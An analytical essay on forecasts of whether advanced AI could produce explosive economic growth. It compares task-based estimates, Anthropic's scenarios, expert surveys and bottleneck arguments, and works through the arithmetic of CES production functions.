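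Davidson's reply was much like the one Clancy describes, in which an economist in 1600 rejects 3 percent growth because it would squeeze centuries of progress into a decade. Davidson said the story doesn't show that 30 percent growth is possible. After Jones pointed out that the claim of an earlier tenfold increase in growth depends heavily on the ancient growth rate used as a starting point, Davidson agreed to rely on that claim less. Jones's argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on the 1600 story or the ancient growth rate.

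A second reviewer gave the lowest number of the four. The published review is unsigned, but the reviewer is probably Vollrath, whom Davidson thanks for comments and whose 2023 post makes much the same argument. The reviewer estimated that if AI could replace people in every task, the probability of explosive growth would be about 0 percent for world output and about 20 percent for productivity. The two numbers differ because people might use their gains to work less, stop accumulating machines they have no use for, or buy goods valued for being made slowly by hand.

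Despite the zero, this reviewer was explicit that the lack of a precedent does not settle the question, since anyone asked in 1750 about future growth would have said zero. The reviewer argued that the report should take growth of 1 to 4 percent as its starting assumption and say under what conditions growth could be faster. The reviewer also argued that extrapolating from past acceleration without a theory would justify absurd forecasts. For example, the reviewer's daughter had tripled in weight in her first year, and at that rate would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18.

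The correspondence that followed makes the zero look too confident. Davidson pointed out that average income worldwide was about a sixth of the American level, so billions of people would want much more before they had enough. The reviewer called this a good counterargument, and later allowed that productivity might stop rising only at 100 or 1,000 times today's level. Output growing 30 percent a year takes less than 18 years to rise a hundredfold. If demand has that much room to grow, its limits can explain why explosive growth would end, but not why it would never start. The reviewer could still argue that productivity growth would slow as people shifted their spending, but that would need an estimate of how fast the shift happens, and neither side had one.

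The third reviewer, also unnamed, spent about seven hours on the material and found Davidson's assessment reasonable. The reviewer thought that models in which ideas become harder to find gave the most plausible account of past growth, and that it would be straightforward to produce explosive growth in such a model by adding AI. On whether growth would exceed 30 percent, the reviewer sided with those who say they don't know, writing "Who knows" and "why not?"

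This reviewer doubted how long explosive growth could last. The reviewer assumed that a person could consume at most $4 billion a year, roughly the increase in Bill Gates's wealth in one recent year. Average output per person was then about $23,000. It would reach $4 billion in 46 years if it grew at 30 percent a year, and in more than 600 years at 2 percent. The reviewer asked what purpose further research would serve after that. The $4 billion ceiling is rough, since a rise in wealth isn't consumption, but the result depends on it surprisingly little. A ceiling of $4 million would still allow almost 20 years of explosive growth. The reviewer concluded that such growth could not continue indefinitely but was conceivable for a few decades, which is all that Davidson's forecast requires.

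Anton Korinek was the most sympathetic of the four to the idea that AI could have a dramatic effect, and he also raised the most unusual objection. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, he agreed that economists should take accelerating growth seriously over periods that matter to people, but warned that energy might limit it early on. His first reaction, though, was to ask "growth in what?" GDP measures what people consume and invest. AI systems might build an economy of their own that doubled every year while human GDP, as officially measured, barely moved. He called this one of his central scenarios. An economist who expects AI to transform the world can therefore forecast slow GDP growth, and would look like a sceptic in a survey that covered only GDP.

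Korinek's review also changed how Davidson stated the argument. The draft had concentrated on whether AI would make labour something that an economy can accumulate. At Korinek's suggestion, Davidson asked this of every input, because the argument depends on whether the inputs that output can buy have increasing returns when taken together. Economists ordinarily improve one another's papers this way, which suggests that the profession was willing to consider the argument.

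### How far apart they remain when the AI is assumed

Several people on both sides have estimated how likely explosive growth is once AI can do all or nearly all of the work that people do, though they answered slightly different questions. Davidson's main text gives a probability of more than one in three. His appendix gives an 80 percent chance that such machines would push growth above 30 percent if nothing unforeseen got in the way, and a 75 percent chance that nothing would, for a combined 60 percent. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu gave their own estimates for growth that stays explosive for at least a decade.

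| Who | Chance of explosive growth, given very broad automation |
|---|---|
| Second reviewer | About 0% for output, about 20% for productivity |
| Clancy | 10 to 20% |
| Davidson | More than a third; about 60% in the appendix |
| Besiroglu | 65% |

The definitions differ a little, which could explain small gaps between the estimates but not the gap between 0 and 65 percent. That gap can't come from different views about whether capable AI will arrive, because the question assumes that it has. Clancy also thought it very likely that growth would pick up, and put most of his 10 to 20 percent near the bottom of the explosive range. He and Besiroglu disagree much less about whether growth would rise than about how much.

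The economists most accepting of the forecasts usually state a condition for explosive growth rather than give its probability. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the theory again and reached a firmer conclusion than in their earlier survey. In the models they consider, fully automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, even if people still do the research. Automating research speeds this up, but may not be enough alone. They are less sure about wages, which could rise or fall because workers would receive a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total. Like the earlier survey, the paper leaves open whether machines will ever do everything.

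### Does economic training get in the way?

Some AI researchers attribute economists' low estimates to their training. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 essay that training in economics makes people treat AI as one more tool. Davidson had earlier made a milder version of this point in *Could AI accelerate economic growth?*, writing that AI may be more than "just one more technology" because it could speed up the development of all the others.

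A student who has learned the Solow model's division between labour and capital will naturally class AI as capital, which has diminishing returns. That suits a spreadsheet program, but it is misleading for a system that could also run the company. AI researchers start from what AI can automate. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes the extent to which AI can automate valuable tasks as perhaps the most important measure of its capabilities. By that measure, a tool is AI that can automate only a few valuable tasks so far.

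Economists have responded by pointing to the record of earlier technologies. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, observes that another doubling of farm productivity would barely register in GDP, and that computing power keeps doubling while growth remains below its 1960s rate. Benjamin Jones had made the same point in his review, noting that computers had been spreading through both production and research for decades and growth had not accelerated. This is a sound warning against inferring fast growth from impressive technology. But tractors and computers left most of the work to people, so their record is limited evidence about machines that leave none, and Harford concedes that there are reasons to speculate that this time is different.

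Economists have repeatedly modelled AI as labour. Hanson did so in 2001, and Trammell and Korinek have reviewed a literature that does the same. The second reviewer of Davidson's report thought that "Y = AK", the equation for an economy with no human labour, was probably right eventually, and considered AI doing research the report's best argument. The reviewer gave the zero after being told to assume AI that replaces everyone, so a habit of thinking of AI as a tool is unlikely to explain it.

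Benjamin Jones was doubtful in 2021 partly because he didn't see machine learning "anywhere close to taking over general cognitive functions". This was a judgement about technology, which is outside his field, and it has held up much less well than his economics, given how much code AI now writes. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) accepts that AI will advance rapidly, but cites an illustrative calculation by Chad Jones in which AI replaces all mental work, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. Spread over twenty years, that would add less than one percentage point a year to growth. But the calculation, as described, covers only a one-time gain. It doesn't allow for technology improving faster once machines do the research, which is the step the forecasters care about most.

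## What economists now forecast, in models and in surveys

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on growth also count one-time gains. An economist lists the tasks that AI can do, estimates how much cheaper AI makes them, and adds up the savings. The justification is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978:

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

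Suppose businesses spend $5 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and new software makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper. They save $1 in every $100, which frees enough labour and equipment to produce about 1 percent more. The theorem uses only the spending share and the cost saving to estimate this gain. It is exact only for small improvements in an economy with competitive markets. A large fall in the cost of bookkeeping changes the share of spending that goes to it, but the formula still uses the old share.

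### One formula, very different answers

Acemoglu (2025) used the formula in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, and got the lowest of the well-known estimates. He started with one study's estimate that AI could be used for 19.9 percent of the economy's tasks. He then used another study's estimate that AI would pay for itself on 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He averaged the savings from two experiments, one with customer service agents and one with office professionals, to get a 27 percent cut in labour costs. Labour is only a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 percent.

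4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

This is the gain over a decade, and American TFP normally grows more than that in one year. (The 0.71 percent figure that people still quote comes from an earlier draft, which used a saving of 15.4 percent.) Acemoglu thinks even the current estimate may be too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may save less on tasks where the right answer depends on context, which would bring the ten-year gain below 0.53 percent.

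Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got about ten times as much.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those on which AI pays for itself | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | about 53% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
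| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

None of these inputs is outlandish. The 60 percent comes from a study that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its individual tasks. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision and is calculated on the assumption that AI never gets cheaper. The same study found that AI would pay for itself on about half of the tasks within ten years if computing costs fell 22 percent a year, and on about 80 percent if they halved every year. Aghion and Bunel based the labour saving on a third experiment as well, in which AI made programmers 56 percent more productive. They get 0.07 points a year with the lowest published value for every input and 1.24 with the highest.

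The inputs to these estimates also keep changing. The blog post *AI Economics* (adhikars11, 2026) compares Acemoglu's result with an estimate that uses the same formula but takes its inputs from records of how people use Anthropic's models. That estimate is 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from past technologies instead of from a list of tasks. If AI does for productivity what electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If it does what computers did in the United States around 2000, it will add 0.8. This method is a useful check on Acemoglu's figure, but it can't show whether AI will have a larger effect than electricity, because it assumes that the effect will be no larger.

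### How independent the estimates are

Cunningham's compendium lists 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The other two, from Korinek's work with Donghyun Suh and Epoch AI's GATE model, are much higher. In both, machines can take over most or all human work.

The twelve forecasts are far from independent, so their agreement on such a low range is weaker evidence than it looks. Two come from largely the same team, and many of the others borrowed from one another. According to Cunningham's summaries, economists at the International Monetary Fund used all three of Acemoglu's main inputs and estimated a gain for Europe of about 1 percent over five years. A study for the European Central Bank used his framework and got about 0.3 points a year. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements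 assumed, rather than estimated, that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, in line with earlier papers, including one from Goldman Sachs, and worked out what would follow for output and inflation.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also used the 23 percent figure. It expects AI to raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth would peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fall to almost nothing. Three of the lowest estimates, including this 50-year one, therefore rely partly on a single study of computer vision at fixed prices. The Penn Wharton calculation also leaves out new products and improvements in quality.

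At the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, the economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief start with savings on tasks, as Acemoglu does, then add two effects. Cheaper output in one industry lowers costs in the industries that buy from it, which raises the total gain. But spending also shifts towards industries that AI improves little, which reduces the gain. In 2024 they estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States. A newer abstract, reproduced by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, raises the range to 0.3 to 0.9. Even the top of the new range would at most roughly double American TFP growth.

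### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's formula does not produce explosive growth over ten years even if AI can do every task, is profitable to use on all of them, and makes labour free. With labour at 57 percent of costs, the formula gives a gain of 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year. One fair objection is that cutting costs by 57 percent lets the same resources produce 2.3 times as much, which works out to 8.8 percent a year, but that is still less than half the rate explosive growth requires.

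The formula can't produce a higher figure because it measures only savings on what the economy already makes. It leaves out both mechanisms behind forecasts of 20 percent growth, reinvestment in machine workers and AI that does research. Since it doesn't test whether those mechanisms would work, its 0.66 percent is a forecast for AI much like that of 2024 and doesn't rebut a forecast about full automation.

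Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their estimate may be a lower bound because it ignores AI's effect on the production of ideas, although they also think a lack of competition among the companies that control data and computing power could hold growth back. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper is about AI's effect on the whole economy but dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence. The essay argues that productivity growth could double if more fields came to rely on large amounts of computing, even without runaway feedback. The objection is fair as a criticism of the paper's scope but weaker as a criticism of its ten-year forecast, since research takes time to reach factories and offices, and 2 percent TFP growth would still be ordinary by the standards of this debate.

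### A model that reaches double digits

Anthropic's scenarios are a better test because they account for AI improving and for businesses buying more equipment in response. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the scenarios, also starts by counting tasks. It assumes that AI affects only cognitive work, the work of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who make up about 62 percent of American workers.

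| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
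| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The third row is the product of the first two. The same calculation with the paper's mid-2026 figures implies that people already did about 1.4 percent of all American work with AI (14 percent of work within AI's reach, times 10 percent actual use). Acemoglu's 4.6 percent was for a whole decade. The two measures differ, but if they are roughly comparable, AI is on course to pass his figure in less than ten years. The modest scenario also outpaces his forecast, with TFP 0.7 percent higher by 2030, a gain he spreads over ten years.

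The middle case's 5.4 percent growth would exceed that of the best year of the dot-com boom, when the American economy grew 4.7 percent. It is also slightly above the 4 to 5 percent that the sceptics Moll and Imas treat as a reasonable baseline. Only the extreme case reaches double digits, and Anthropic says that would probably require self-improving AI and quick adoption.

The extreme case reaches 15 percent growth on modest assumptions. It has no capable robots, and AI does 30 percent of all work. Korinek and colleagues assume that this work is a poor substitute for the rest, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti assume an even lower value in their own work on automation. Faster research contributes little, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably too low, since they leave out some of the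 feedback between research and automation. Nearly all of the growth comes from replacing cognitive workers within a few years and equipping the machines that replace them.

The 15 percent growth rate applies only during a transition, because the model caps AI's reach at 62 percent of work. Growth would have to fall back once AI had taken over office work, unless robots or faster research came next. The result also depends on how easily businesses can obtain capital. In the main version of the extreme scenario, the stock of machines, buildings and software ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI, and GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher. GDP is only 21 percent higher if capital is much harder to obtain, and 43 percent higher if businesses can get as much as they want at the usual return.

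The extreme figure is probably too high because the model leaves out demand. As Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, the model counts what the economy can produce but not whether anyone can afford to buy it. In the extreme scenario, nearly 12 percent of all workers are unemployed, and workers' total income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, while the income of people who own capital is 81 percent higher. Owners of capital might spend or invest all of that income, but if they didn't, sales would fall short and growth would be slower. Korinek and colleagues concede that their model doesn't include this effect.

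They also attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so 15.4 percent is not a forecast. People often mistake the output of growth models for forecasts. GATE's default settings, for example, produce growth of 30 percent a year by 2035, but Cunningham quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, saying he doesn't expect the United States to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

### Asking economists directly

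The University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center regularly polls a panel of prominent economists. In a poll that Karger and colleagues date to 2025, it asked whether they agreed that AI would bring "a substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. Most were uncertain how large the effect would be, though they agreed that AI would raise productivity.

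Some panelists added comments. Acemoglu wrote that substantial growth would require applications that raise productivity, which "aren't around yet." Chad Syverson of Chicago expected substantial gains, though he thought the statistics would probably understate them at first. Pete Klenow of Stanford wrote only that the stock market seemed to be pricing in such growth. Kenneth Judd, also at Stanford, agreed that AI had the potential but worried that greater income inequality could lead to policies that slow progress.

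A poll like this can't separate an economist who expects growth to rise from 1.5 to 2.5 percent from one who expects 20 percent, because both could call the increase substantial. It also sets no assumption about how good the AI will be. A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, addressed both problems. Karger and colleagues ran it between October 2025 and February 2026, and asked for numerical forecasts under different assumptions about AI.

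Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organizations), 38 "superforecasters" with proven records of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public. Everyone read descriptions of three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can write literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
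- With moderate progress, AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- With rapid progress, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

These things counted only if AI could do them as cheaply and reliably as people. The descriptions covered what AI could do, and the organizers reminded respondents that laws or habits might delay its use.

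On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress (47 percent for moderate and 14 percent for rapid). Yet their median forecast for American growth was 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, just above the recent average of 2.4 percent. The table shows the forecasts for 2045 to 2049.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Growth, all things considered | Growth if progress is rapid | 80% range if progress is rapid |
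|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

The economists expected faster growth in the late 2020s than eight of the nine official and private forecasts Karger and colleagues used for comparison, most of which were around 2 percent. None of the four groups expected anything close to explosive growth, not even the AI experts when they assumed rapid progress. The economists thought rapid progress would leave the economy about a quarter larger in 2050 than they otherwise expected, a gain that an economy growing 20 percent a year would make in about 15 months.

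Median forecasts don't show whether some people expect extreme growth. Karger and colleagues also combined all the economists' answers into one distribution for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress. A tenth of the probability lay above 8.4 percent growth. For the AI experts, at least a tenth lay at 10 percent or above. The organizers capped the combined distributions at 10 percent to stop a few answers from dominating, and they say some experts went well beyond the cap. The published distributions therefore show that economists as a group give growth above 10 percent a small chance, but not how much of that chance is for 20 or 30 percent.

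### The reasons they gave

Respondents also had to explain their forecasts. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, pointing to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity. Others expected trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration to cancel out some of the gains. A third group cited shortages of chips and energy and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Karger and colleagues add that a number of economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

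That last reason is the kind of incredulity that Clancy describes, but the others concern particular steps by which capable AI would lead to a larger economy. Most of these economists engaged with the argument, at least when they were paid to write down their reasons.

The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly wrote about scientific breakthroughs, which they thought would outweigh anything slowing growth. Some doubted that American GDP would still be meaningful, or that the United States would still exist.

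In *Groupthink*, a blog post drafted with the help of an AI model, a critic writing as thinkingaides points out that economists give two kinds of reasons for their low forecasts. Chip shortages limit how much AI anyone can use, while an ageing population slows growth with or without AI. If ageing takes half a point off growth in every scenario, it can't explain why growth is only one point higher with rapid progress than without it. Only slow adoption and shortages can explain that, so, although the critic doesn't draw this conclusion, the forecasts depend on those two reasons much more than a list of the economists' worries suggests.

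### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded from his compendium that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, Acemoglu and Korinek would forecast similar growth if they agreed on what machines will be able to do.

Karger and colleagues could test Cunningham's claim because they had asked all respondents to forecast growth under the same assumption of rapid AI progress. The forecasts spread out under that assumption, although they should have moved closer together if Cunningham were right. For the late 2020s, the middle 80 percent of the economists' combined distribution ran from 0.7 to 4.6 percent growth without the assumption and from 1.2 to 6.4 percent with it. Some of that spread reflects each economist's own uncertainty rather than disagreement among them. But Karger and colleagues found that different beliefs about what capable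 AI would do to the economy explained more of the variation than different beliefs about how fast it would arrive.

Economists' views on how fast AI will progress have little effect on their growth forecasts if they expect even very capable machines to raise growth only slightly. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference in probability changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant growth of 20 percent, the same difference would change expected growth by more than two points.

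Cunningham's conclusion may still be right about the published models, which make very different assumptions about what AI can do. In Acemoglu's model, AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks, while in Korinek and Suh's it affects all of them. The survey's respondents all read the same descriptions of AI, and even the most advanced AI described surpassed people at most tasks but not all. Economists who disagree about the effects of that AI could still agree about a world in which human labour was no longer needed.

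The finding also suggests that the survey's growth forecasts may go out of date more slowly than its estimate of AI progress. The survey closed in February 2026, and anyone who has followed AI since then might reasonably put the chance of rapid progress well above 14 percent. But based on the median answer, an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast for the late 2040s only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent.

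### How far to trust the survey

The survey's sample may not represent the profession. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3 percent, finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The 69 economists who took part were younger than those invited, more often European, and less widely published. Only two of them came from the list of Nobel laureates and other famous economists the organizers had invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and location, which made little difference. But no adjustment can correct for interest in the subject, and people willing to spend that long on questions about AI probably think about it more than their colleagues do. If that makes them expect more from AI, the profession as a whole is even more sceptical than the survey suggests.

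The blog post also objects that even the slow scenario is optimistic about AI. That looked arguable when the survey began, but it has become harder to defend as AI has improved. Another objection is to questions that asked people to guess which scenario a panel of experts would choose, and to how little the public earned for answering them. Members of the public got $30 or $40 for the whole survey, while experts got at least $500. This is a good reason to give the public's answers little weight, but it doesn't affect the economists' answers.

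A more serious flaw is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers 2025 to 2029. Even with rapid progress, most of those years would pass before the AI described existed. The economists' forecast of 3.3 percent growth for that period, assuming rapid progress, is therefore very weak evidence about the effects of such AI. Their forecast for the late 2040s is a better test, although in principle someone could expect an explosion in the 2030s that was over by 2045. The economists' other answers make it unlikely that they expected this. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected the typical household to have a real income of about $100,000 in 2050, up from $80,610 in 2023. That is incompatible with output growing severalfold in a decade, unless nearly all of the gains went to the rich.

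People also seem to have started their growth forecasts from the historical figure the organizers showed them, without fully accounting for their own views about AI. Depending on the question, 11 to 21 percent of the economists' answers were inconsistent in a way that suggests this. In those answers, the economists gave rapid AI progress a real chance and expected a wide range of outcomes if it happened, but their overall forecasts were too narrow to include those outcomes.

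A newer poll supports the same conclusion. In an August 2026 Anthropic survey of 10,980 American adults, Korinek and colleagues asked what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, and how much time it would save. They didn't ask about growth, but used their model to calculate the growth that each person's answers implied. The median was 5.3 percent. When Karger and colleagues asked the public about growth directly, the median answer for the late 2020s was 2.4 percent. The comparison is rough because the surveys took place months apart and covered slightly different periods, and only 3,259 people answered all of Anthropic's questions. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a person's beliefs about AI and about growth can have different sources. Nobody has run the same exercise with economists.

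The answers about work may be the most revealing in Karger and colleagues' survey. Assuming rapid progress, with machines better than people at most tasks and no more expensive by 2030, the economists expected AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours in 2050. They expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work, compared with about 62 percent now, and unemployment of only 6 percent. They were evidently picturing people still doing most jobs. That is compatible with very capable machines only if something other than the machines' limitations keeps people employed.

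## The bottleneck argument and its replies

Economists who expect modest growth even from very capable machines usually argue that bottlenecks will limit it. An economy needs many things at once. When it becomes extremely good at producing a few of them, those few become cheap, but the rest stay about as scarce as before.

In his review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones cited an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine in 2018. Farming used to make up about half of GDP and now makes up a couple of percent. Because food has become so cheap, people spend most of their money on other things, and even a machine that productive adds little to total output. Computing is a more extreme case, having advanced for decades without speeding up growth. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30 percent a year. Chad Jones, quoted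 by Conversable Economist, says an ordinary desktop machine is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom to about 3 percent now. Although computers have become widespread, their price has fallen faster than their use has grown.

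The Baumol effect is named after the economist William Baumol, who described it in 1967. As fast-improving goods become cheap, spending shifts towards goods whose productivity grows slowly. Benjamin Jones's examples of these include generating electricity, travelling across town, and fixing a broken window or limb. Because statisticians weight each good's growth by its share of spending, the slow goods increasingly determine how fast GDP grows.

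### How much output a bottleneck allows

Economists usually put this into a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a₁X₁^((s−1)/s) + a₂X₂^((s−1)/s) + …)^(s/(s−1))

Y is total output, each X is the amount of one task that gets done, and each a is the weight of that task. The letter s, which earlier stood for the saving rate, is now the elasticity of substitution. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about s percent more of it relative to the other. When s is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the extra use doesn't make up for the lower price, so the cheaper task's share of spending falls.

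Take two tasks of equal weight with s = 1/2. The formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/X₁ + 1/X₂), and if both tasks start at 1, output is 1. Doing ten times as much of the first task raises output to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and an infinite amount raises it to 2. So the first tenfold improvement adds 82 percent to output, the second adds 9 percent, and all later ones combined add 1 percent.

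The same thing happens with many tasks. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at a share f of them, and the amount that gets done of every other task stays the same. The terms for the automated tasks drop out of the sum, and output rises by the factor

(1 − f)^(−s/(1−s))

If some tasks matter more than others, f is their share of GDP. The table shows the factor for three values of s and, in brackets, the yearly growth it would add if the change took 15 years.

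| Share of tasks automated | s = 0.3 | s = 1/2 | s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 (2%) | 2 (5%) | 4 (10%) |
| 90% | 2.7 (7%) | 10 (17%) | 100 (36%) |
| 99% | 7.2 (14%) | 100 (36%) | 10,000 (85%) |

### Fifty percent or fourfold

In 2021, Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI did half of the economy's tasks and became infinitely productive at them, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson replied the same year that with a standard elasticity of 2/3, output would quadruple.

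Davidson's arithmetic is right for that elasticity. Jones called his own value "the usual bottleneck parameter" but didn't say what it was. An elasticity of about 0.37 gives his answer. So does an elasticity of 1/2 combined with a common shortcut, in which the gain is roughly f × s/(1 − s), where f is the share of the economy automated and s is the elasticity. But the shortcut works only when f is small, and here f is 1/2. The exact gain at an elasticity of 1/2 is 100 percent.

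The evidence on the elasticity favours Jones. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite several studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. The estimates in those studies run from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on s, because firms replace labour with capital partly by automating more tasks, whereas s is defined for a fixed set of automated tasks. Davidson's 2/3 is therefore near the top of a range of upper limits. At 0.3, automating half of all tasks raises output by 35 percent, which is less than the figure Jones gave.

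They also disagreed about timing. Davidson expected very large gains before the Baumol effect set in. Jones didn't see how there could be a delay, since prices fall as soon as quantities rise. Jones is right that the effect starts at once, but the gains can still be large. In the two-task example, spending shifts from the beginning and output still nearly doubles. How fast the economy grows during the transition depends on how long the transition takes. If output quadruples over five years, it grows 32 percent a year, and if it rises 50 percent over the same period, it grows a little over 8 percent a year.

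Jones found sustained growth of 30 percent a year very hard to believe, but he conceded that a limited period of it, "like a decade", seemed more plausible. Sceptics seldom mention this concession. A decade of growth at that rate would multiply output by about 14. With s = 1/2 and nobody changing jobs, such an increase would require machines to become infinitely productive at 93 percent of tasks.

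### From half the tasks to nearly all of them

The forecasters have shares like that in mind, so the lower rows of the table matter more to them than the first. With s = 1/2, automating 90 percent of tasks over 15 years adds about 17 percent a year to growth, and automating 99 percent adds about 36 percent. Even with s = 0.3, the last row gives 14 percent, above the peak rate of the East Asian economies. These figures are too high because they assume that machines are infinitely productive, and nothing that runs on chips and electricity is. They also depend on the 15-year period. The 17 percent figure comes from a tenfold increase, which would add less than 5 percent a year if it took 50 years.

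In another respect the table understates output, because it assumes that people do nothing else once machines have taken over their tasks. If workers were spread evenly over all the tasks, and those whose tasks are automated all move to the tasks that remain, automating 90 percent of the tasks leaves ten times as many workers for each of the rest. Output is then ten times the figure in the table, and the exponent in the formula changes from −s/(1−s) to −1/(1−s).

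| Share of tasks automated | s = 0.3, workers stay | s = 0.3, workers move | s = 1/2, workers stay | s = 1/2, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

Some of the most quoted low estimates in this debate come from assuming that displaced workers do not move to other jobs. Jones and Tonetti consider AI that is infinitely good at everything a person could do remotely with a computer. They take this work to account for half of what workers earn, or a third of GDP, and at s = 0.3 they find that GDP rises by less than a fifth. This calculation leaves half of the workforce, measured by pay, idle. If those workers moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by about 48 percent. If firms also doubled the equipment in the rest of the economy to match,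 GDP would be 2.4 times its original level.

Not everyone could switch jobs easily. Many office workers would make poor electricians, at least for some years, and some jobs can't absorb many more people. Ten teachers in a kindergarten class don't teach ten times as much as one. The true gain is probably between the two columns. At 90 percent automation and s = 0.3, that means anything from 2.7 to 27 times current output, which is far too wide a range to settle whether growth would be explosive.

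### What the economists' models add

The static formula leaves out how fast automation proceeds. Aghion, Jones and Jones put this at the centre of their model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, neither people nor machines get better at any given task, and growth comes from machines taking over more tasks. As machines take over a task, people concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output, but the existing machines are spread over more tasks, which lowers output until investment catches up.

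Growth therefore stays higher only if machines keep taking over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year. If that share is x, automation adds about x/(1 − s) to yearly growth once the split of income between workers and machine owners stabilizes. With s = 0.3, automating 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year adds just under 3 percentage points.

Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast firms have automated tasks by having ChatGPT list 150 essential tasks for each of several industries and estimate how automated each task was at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so people lost about 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks to machines each year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950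 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) since then would not have happened.

That last result is good evidence that bottlenecks are real, because it shows how little the economy would have gained from ever better machines on a fixed set of tasks. But the result depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half the rate in those answers, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

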